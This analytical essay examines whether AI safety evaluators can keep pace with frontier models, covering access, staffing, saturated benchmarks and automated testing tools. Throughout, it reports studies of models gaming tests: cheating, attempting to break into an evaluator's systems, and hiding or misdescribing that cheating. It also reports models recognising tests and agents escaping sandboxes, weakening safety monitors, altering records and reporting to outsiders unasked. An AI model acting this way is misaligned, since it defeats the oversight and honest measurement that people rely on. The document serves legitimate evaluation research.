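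Evaluators who miss the early window can test the public version, but they may learn much less from it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when several independent organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days.

The EU relies less on developers' goodwill. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their developers and impose sanctions. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it can request access to models and inspect a developer's premises, according to the trade publication Forkast. A developer therefore can't just stop cooperating if it dislikes an evaluator's findings. However, the powers are weaker before release, because the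 Act may not cover models still in development. AISI has no regulatory power, but in the best cases it has had access to models at that stage.

A legal right of access leads to more evaluations only where lack of access was limiting them. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, mostly people with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If 40 people each worked 44 weeks a year and spent half their time on testing, that would provide 880 staff-weeks of testing a year. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 28 new models a year above the EU's computing threshold, so each could get about 31 staff-weeks, enough for ten people to test it for three weeks. If each model also received five major updates that needed equally thorough tests, each test would get about five staff-weeks.

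So the Office could probably test a handful of models in depth each year, or most new ones once, but not every new model and its updates. That assumes its staff have the right skills. In the international joint exercises, Adan and colleagues classify the Office as running tests that others had designed. It can hire outside experts, and METR already has a contract to advise it, but this leaves METR's researchers less available for other work. A report by the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If about 40 people do this work today, their number would have to grow by around 40% a year to reach that target.

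Even with few staff, the Office can use its powers to make developers do more. Requesting test results takes far less of its time than running the tests, and the possibility of an inspection gives developers a reason to answer honestly. But somebody at the Office must know enough to recognise a poor answer.

### Secure places to test

Evaluators now also need secure facilities, because AI agents have acted outside their test environments. Ticong reports that AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs during the cyber testing that led to its pause in 2026. At that rate, a 12-run evaluation would have about a 64% chance of including at least one such run. The rate would differ for other models and settings, and AISI deliberately made the conditions more permissive than in commercial use, but evaluators can't assume that such behaviour is too rare to plan for.

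Developers have tightened their rules as well. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and strengthened containment and monitoring. When it released Mythos 5.1, it disclosed that the model had reached beyond its environment during a partner's test, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

Stronger containment takes engineers' time, and small organisations also have to protect their systems from outsiders. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which are more secure but open to fewer people.

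The number of secure places could therefore limit how many dangerous tests evaluators can run. A hypothetical facility that ran two two-week evaluations at a time could complete 52 a year. That would be more than enough to test 15 new frontier models once each, but too few if each model also needed five retests, which would bring the total to 90.

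## How tests lose their value

An evaluator with enough staff, computing, access and secure facilities can complete a test and still learn very little from it. Models may score so high that the test no longer tells them apart (saturation), they may get their results by cheating, or they may recognise the test and change their behaviour. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a multinational review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that the gap between what models can do and what anyone can verify as safe keeps widening, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*. That gap can widen even if evaluators complete more tests every year, so the formula for capacity needs another term:

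*effective capacity = evaluations completed × share that remain informative*

In the earlier invented example, evaluators completed about 45% more evaluations each year. If the share of informative evaluations fell by 31% a year, their effective capacity would not grow (1.45 × 0.69 ≈ 1).

The share of tests that are still informative is hard to measure, partly because it depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A model that passes a hacking test without cheating has shown that it can hack, even if every other model passes too. But a test of dangerous ability can reassure people only while models fail it, so once nearly all models pass, evaluators mainly lose the ability to rule out danger.

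### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result verified by ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

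The successor to ARC-AGI-2 could not rank frontier models in March because they all failed nearly everything. Once a model scores 100%, the test also has no room to measure a better one. ARC-AGI-2 lasted longer. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the test in May 2025, and it took another 18 months for a model to reach 95.8%.

However, GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz gives for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The test can therefore still measure improvement on the standard setup, but no longer on the adapted one. The adapted result is more useful to a safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, while the standard setup allows a fairer comparison between the two models.

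### When the longest tasks are too short

AISI has had the same problem with the hacking tasks it uses to calculate time horizons. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed its tight token limit.

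To calculate a horizon, an evaluator fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which the success rate drops to 80%. If a model solves every task, the curve never drops, and the results are equally consistent with a horizon of 15 hours and one of 300. AISI found that horizons became impossible to calculate without the token limit, so it keeps the limit, although this understates what models can do.

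Six tasks are also very few. A model that could solve only 80% of tasks like these would still have a 26% chance of solving all six (0.8^6).

METR ran short of hard tasks even faster. In January 2026 it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, which tightened its estimates for the most capable models, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). By 8 May it had added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An early version of Mythos Preview had just reached "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

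The times people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what any one model can do.

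When a model is too capable for METR's longest tasks to measure, METR combines several weaker kinds of evidence. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. It didn't find one, and the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. The long-term trend and a little information from Anthropic also supported this conclusion.

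METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds other sources of evidence, such as open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure, another to work out how to mimic sunlight) and public information about how AI performs in real work. It also considers whether expected evidence is missing, since a very capable model should leave visible signs of what it can do. This evidence covers more than timed tasks do, but it takes more judgement to interpret, and METR said a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

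### Does each new test cost more than the last?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that replacing used-up tests will become steadily more expensive. In their model, how well a question tells frontier models apart depends on two things:

*value of a question = closeness of its difficulty to the models' ability × (1 − exposure)*

A test question's exposure, scored from 0 to 1, is high if the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to its format. As models improve, only the hardest questions are still useful. Esposito and Zhang think that few people can write such questions, because the work takes deep knowledge of a field, an understanding of how AI fails and skill in designing tests. They conclude that costs rise ever more steeply while the supply of experts barely grows. They also expect private test-makers to invest too little,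 since most of the benefit of a good test goes to other people.

The part about easy questions fits what happened to the AISI and METR tasks. But Esposito and Zhang's model assumes the steep rise in cost, which they did not measure. Their evidence is pay data for over 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform for AI training and evaluation work. People doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than people doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This supports the claim that the best experts are scarce. But the data come from a single platform and do not show that these experts' pay rises as models improve. A premium of that size would also hardly stop a government institute from hiring them.

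Difficult tests don't always need elite authors. The best models of March 2026 failed at ARC-AGI-3's puzzles, which people could solve. MirrorCode takes its tasks from existing programs, which already supply much of the difficulty. These approaches are less useful for testing specific dangerous skills. Specialists spent five months building Zero Energy, and both Astra models then solved it.

Costs could also rise because the tasks have to get longer. If horizons grow 5.9-fold a year, as in AISI's earlier estimate, evaluators would need a 71-hour task in a year to challenge models as much as a 12-hour task does now. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, paying three experts to attempt the longer task would cost about $32,000, compared with $5,400 for the shorter one. Evaluators can save that money by asking experts to estimate the time instead, as AISI already does for more than half of its hacking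 tasks, but this makes the horizons less certain.

Some tests need expensive materials. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of CAISI's reported annual funding. Each flaw would also become unsuitable for the test once somebody published it.

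One frontier AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself. If so, evaluators may be able to use AI to find them much more cheaply. The argument that costs will rise is therefore strongest for realistic tests of dangerous skills and much weaker for testing in general.

### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI had set up one task wrongly, which made it impossible. A model working on that task wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which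 set off a security alert.

AISI had another AI model read the full record of every attempt and label any cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had already found. The monitor may still miss cases, so the cheating rates are minimums. They appear below with rates from *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public tracker covering 25 scenarios that the security company Gray Swan launched in December.

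| Model | Tester | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | AISI | 14.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gray Swan | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Gray Swan | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Gray Swan | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan | 62.8% |

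*AISI's rates are from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The two testers used different tasks, so their rates are not comparable with each other.*

AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and thinks training methods matter a lot. Gray Swan's figures fit that view, since two Google models differ by more than 50 percentage points. If training explains the differences, developers should be able to make evaluators' work easier. But a low rate could also mean a model hides its cheating better, and AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect.

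Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

An automated monitor saves a lot of reading but misses some cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 126 of 1,000 runs, which is GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. A hypothetical monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs would leave people about 157 runs to read and miss about 13 cheating runs. Those 13 may not matter if the model honestly succeeds in half its runs. But if it honestly succeeds in only nine runs, and the 13 missed runs all count as successes, the evaluator would report more than twice the true number of successes.

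Cheating therefore reduces both terms in the formula for effective capacity, because it makes some results worthless and checking for it slows down the rest. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its time-horizon evaluations should take about a day, but says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks and partly because several people have to review the suspicious runs. Even then, the result can be useless, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

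### Models that recognise a test

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*.

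A model that detects it is being tested might behave better than usual or deliberately fail. This mainly makes failures in tests of ability and good results in tests of behaviour less trustworthy, because a model can't easily fake a success such as an attack on a network.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the latest measurements, which come from Anthropic's automated audits of its own models. An investigator examined each transcript with tools that read signs of the model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of the test was connected to a specific choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

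cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A simple calculation shows why the omission matters. If *a* is the share of transcripts in which awareness affects the model, then

*observed misbehaviour = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware*

If *a* is 43% and the model never misbehaves when it is aware, an audit that finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts implies a rate of 3.5% when the model is unaware (2% ÷ 0.57). That error would be tolerable for most purposes, but the calculation assumes that awareness is equally common in every kind of scenario. If models most easily recognise extreme scenarios as tests, such as a chance to escape human control, an audit could give almost no information about the cases that matter most. Awareness may also change the model's choices without making them any better,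 in which case the audit's figure needs no correction.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These problems arose together in the second half of 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were safe enough. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed.

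In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

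This was a fairly light review of one document, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. But Anthropic requested no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing is fragile. If the risk is low because models aren't capable enough, testers have to keep showing that they aren't, and they can't do that with saturated tests. METR had already failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated.

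Tests of models' intentions are not ready to replace other safety tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game them.

### What the remedies achieve

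One remedy is to let evaluators see much more than test results. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The access seems to have affected METR's findings. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

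Outsiders can check little of the reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. This kind of assessment needs experienced people, so METR could not quickly extend it to dozens of developers.

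Another option is to keep changing the scenarios. Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original tests of whether models would resort to blackmail. But when researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog tried new simulated workplaces, they still found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. New scenarios can reveal problems that a familiar test no longer shows, but testers have to keep inventing them.

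Keeping the questions secret should also make a test last longer. Esposito and Zhang recommend hiding the questions while publishing how the test-makers choose them, check for leaks and retire old ones. They assume this benefit in their model and have not measured how much longer a secret test would last. Secrecy also doesn't help when AI models become good enough to pass without having seen the questions, which is how AISI's hacking tasks stopped being useful.

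The remedy with the clearest measured effect is to imitate real use before release. In June 2026 OpenAI reported using about 1.3 million conversations to simulate a new model's deployment and predict its behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, so if the predicted rate of a behaviour was 10 in every 100,000 messages, the true rate would typically be between about 7 and 15. Realistic conversations should also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. But the method works only for behaviour that occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages. It would miss behaviour that occurs once in a million messages, which would still occur about 1,000 times in a billion.

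## Using AI systems as evaluators

A person reading one conversation a minute would need about 12 working years to get through the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's simulated deployment. Testing on that scale is practical only if AI models do most of the reading. If they can also do much of an evaluator's other work, testing has a real chance of keeping pace.

Evaluators' capacity has so far depended heavily on how fast they can hire, but AI labour can grow much faster. Evaluators can use each better model that developers release, and run hundreds of copies without recruiting anyone. If they used a constant share of the world's capacity to run agents, their AI labour would grow 4.6-fold a year at the recent rate, while demand in the earlier invented example only doubled. Longer test attempts would use up some of that computing. A bigger problem is that people would still set the pace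 unless AI could do nearly all of an evaluation.

### An automated evaluation, step by step

AI can already do much of the work of safety testing. Two examples are Petri and Bloom, free tools from Anthropic. Petri looks for many kinds of bad behaviour, while Bloom measures one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri 3.0, which integrates Bloom, came out in May 2026. Anthropic handed Petri to an evaluation nonprofit at the same time, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

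An evaluation starts with a question, such as whether models would blackmail someone to protect their own goals. To test this with Petri, a researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation, such as an AI agent overseeing email at a fictional company. Petri first came with 111 seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181. People write and revise the seeds, spending most of that time thinking of behaviours and situations worth testing. Bloom automates more of this step. The researcher describes a behaviour, and a model analyses how it might arise and then invents the scenarios (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025).

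Next, an AI "auditor" runs each scenario on the target model. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses, so nobody has to build an email system or write hundreds of fake emails. Petri's auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. *Petri*, a summary of Anthropic's technical report, mentions a test that took about 15 minutes to recreate with the tool, compared with more than an afternoon from scratch.

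Another model, the judge, then grades the transcripts. Petri's judge scores each one on 36 qualities, including deception and sycophancy, and picks out the most worrying for people to read. Bloom's judge scores the chosen behaviour from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. For Bloom's launch, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. They designed, refined and generated these tests in a few days. At ten minutes per conversation, a person would need 3,200 hours to read them all.

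Details that the auditor invents can reveal to a model that it is being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had a separate model check each of the auditor's moves for realism, and people rewrote the seeds. Together, the two measures cut the rate at which Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47%, compared with 37% for the checker alone and 22% for the new seeds alone. But the more realistic scenarios also made the temptations harder to notice, and some models missed them. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the instructions and software that the model would have in real use.

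These tools can't replace a cyber range, because an auditor that makes up a network's responses can't show whether an attack would work on a real network. A test like Zero Energy still needs a network that somebody has built.

### Checking the grader against people

People check a judge's reliability by scoring a sample of transcripts themselves and comparing their scores with the judge's. Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean the model ranked the transcripts in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean no relationship. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often on very low and very high scores, which is useful for a tool that counts high scores. The serious disagreements involved jargon-heavy transcripts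 and borderline behaviour. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for Petri's judge in its announcements of the tool's three versions.

A correlation of 0.86 is encouraging, but with 40 transcripts the true value could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, which probably inflates both results. A correlation also doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong. Even a judge that made no mistakes on 40 transcripts could have an error rate of up to 7%.

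Errors like these matter most when the behaviour is rare. If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can correct its results:

*true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

Suppose a judge flags 6% of transcripts. If it catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones, the true rate of bad behaviour is 2.3%. If it wrongly flags 5% instead, the true rate is 1.2%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 4% to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,500 good transcripts. At ten minutes each, that is 250 hours of work, and they might have to repeat it for each new judge or type of behaviour.

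Evaluators can also plant a fault and see whether the tool finds it. Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show ten unusual traits, one at a time, and hid those instructions from the auditor and the judge. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for every trait except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is a good result, although a trait that a model displays on instruction is probably easier to find than one it has learned to hide.

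### How much faster an evaluation can get

The benefit of automation depends on how much of the work remains with people. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for the same problem in computing, where only part of a program can run faster:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

Here *f* is the share of the work that becomes faster and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. If AI does 80% of an evaluation at 20 times the speed, the whole evaluation takes 0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 20, or 24%, of the original time, which makes it about 4.2 times faster.

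| Share automated | 20 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit if AI's part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

*Overall speed-up, calculated from the formula.*

With 80% of the work automated, an evaluation that used to take six weeks would take about a week and a half, including 1.2 weeks of human work. Making the AI five times faster would add little to that speedup, while automating 95% of the work would more than double it.

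In the earlier invented example, coverage had fallen to 19% by year 3. A 4.2-fold speed-up would raise it to 79%, and a 10.3-fold speed-up would allow full coverage and start to clear the backlog. But to hold coverage steady after that, the human part of each evaluation would have to keep shrinking by the same 27.5% a year, from 20% of the original work to 14.5% after one year and 7.6% after three.

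The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking takes 10% of the original time, the 4.2-fold gain falls to 2.9. Waiting limits the gain too. If a three-week evaluation includes a week of waiting for the developer's answers and approval, automation can't make it more than three times faster.

### How well AI does research

OpenAI's staff use agents for many tasks that resemble an evaluator's, such as writing code and watching for faults. The company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how agents are speeding up its research. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Better models may not explain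 the whole rise, since researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those involving writing code to run models for users, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

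The share of labour saved differs from these rates because checking also takes time. If someone delegates every task, spends 10% of each task's normal time checking the result, and redoes the failures from scratch, the human time left is the failure rate plus 10%.

| Task | Agents' success rate | Human time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 31% | 3.2 |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 64% | 1.6 |
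| Four to eight hours, October | 35% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Code for running models | 25% | 85% | 1.2 |

*Success rates are OpenAI's estimates. The rest is an illustrative calculation.*

The table may be too pessimistic, since a failed attempt often contains something usable. It may also be too optimistic, because people won't spot every failure in a brief check. In October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reported.

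AI does much better when a test can score its work automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one type of bad behaviour in a small open-weight model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. They significantly reduced all ten failures in the study, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

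Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures these ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. However, only the agents could learn from their scores, and their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The agents' cost advantage is clearer. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, though this excludes the graphics chips for training.

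In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the early version's Petri-based alignment score reached 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So an older model may be able to help make a newer one safer, at least for failures that evaluators already know how to measure.

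This research does not reduce the need for good tests. The agents made over 1,600 attempts in total, and the value of each score depended on benchmarks that people had chosen and validated. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others.

Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

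The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for human researchers was 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both are among the best models at general agent tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so almost all the scores are compatible with guessing, and small differences between models mean little.

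TASTE may somewhat understate how well models judge proposals. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each proposal answers it. Better instructions might help with this. The human standard is also imprecise, because experts agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions and the removal of less certain judgements.

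Evaluators need this kind of judgement to decide which dangers to test for and whether a strange result matters. The evidence so far suggests that AI can do most of the work of running and grading a well-defined behavioural test, but much less of the planning and interpretation. For a whole evaluation, a two- to fourfold gain seems more plausible today than a tenfold one.

### Do AI graders share the models' blind spots?

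A judge that learned from similar data to the model it is grading may accept the same mistakes. Adding a second judge helps less than it seems to if both tend to miss the same things. If each judge misses a share *m* of bad transcripts and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

*share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)*

If two AI judges each miss 10% of bad transcripts and their misses are independent, only 1% of bad transcripts get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second judge catches less than half of what the first one missed.

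Chen and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to power the agents in their main experiments and to check suspicious runs for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others had copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. Any cheating that Opus 4.8 failed to recognize would be missing from the count.

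Using a mix of models should help. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used auditors from two developers and judges from three (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), which gave 1,086 scores for each model tested. The choice of auditor also matters. When Gupta and colleagues had different models run the same scenarios, GPT-5 barely brought out one planted trait that the other auditors found easily. But models from different developers probably share some errors, because they learn from much of the same public text.

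Models can also favour themselves when they act as evaluators. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure this bias in four Claude models and ranked them in the same order as Anthropic's earlier test. Claude Sonnet 4's bias fell when it had more time to reason, because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Testers can therefore detect this bias, and can avoid some of it by never having a model grade itself.

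AI evaluators may also interfere with the tests. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Chen and colleagues guarded against interference by using the operating system to block the agents' access to the hidden test data, and by refusing to score any code that had changed since its approval. These precautions don't depend on the agents behaving well, but engineers have to build and maintain them.

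Shared blind spots weaken a clean result much more than a worrying one. If Petri finds a model deceiving its user, a person can read the transcript and confirm the problem within minutes. Anthropic similarly says that individual cases of bad behaviour are informative whatever the overall scores. If Petri finds nothing, the person running the test has to trust that the auditor created the right situations and that the judge would have noticed any problem. AI evaluators can therefore greatly increase the number of problems found even before they can be trusted to clear a model.

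### Developers speed up too

AI won't help evaluators catch up with developers if it speeds up both equally. By Anthropic's own measure, which relies partly on Claude's ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that newer models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

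The effect on coverage is a simple ratio:

*change in coverage = evaluators' speed-up ÷ growth in demand*

If demand grew 1.9-fold and evaluators became 4.2 times faster, coverage would rise 2.2-fold. If evaluators became only 1.6 times faster, coverage would fall by 16%. METR's figure measures how fast models improve rather than how many models developers release, so it is only a rough guide to demand. But the second outcome can happen. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, human review covered a shrinking share of changes even as automated review spread.

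Developers can also direct AI towards safety. At OpenAI, work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff who moved from other teams and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. The increase therefore depended on managers' decisions as well as better tools, and managers could reverse it.

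Independent evaluators may struggle to pay for as much AI labour as developers use. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October. If 100 technical staff at AISI did the same for 220 days a year, it would cost about $53 million, probably more than half of the institute's annual £66 million. CAISI's reported funding of $10 million would cover only 19 people. Most evaluators need less AI labour than an OpenAI researcher. Developers could also give them free usage, but would then be funding evaluations of their own systems.

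### Deciding what counts as harm

Even a perfect AI evaluator needs someone to tell it what to look for. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests differ from ordinary ones because they involve value judgements. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but it may be less safe, because the ability that makes it a good chemistry tutor also lets it give dangerous help that GPT-2 could not.

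In Petri's first tests, some models that found evidence of wrongdoing at a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders without permission. Anthropic thought this generally inappropriate for current systems, because they often have limited information and can misunderstand it, though a few people might want an AI system to report wrongdoing this way. Some models also tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. An AI judge can count these reports reliably, but people have to decide whether reporting real fraud is a fault.

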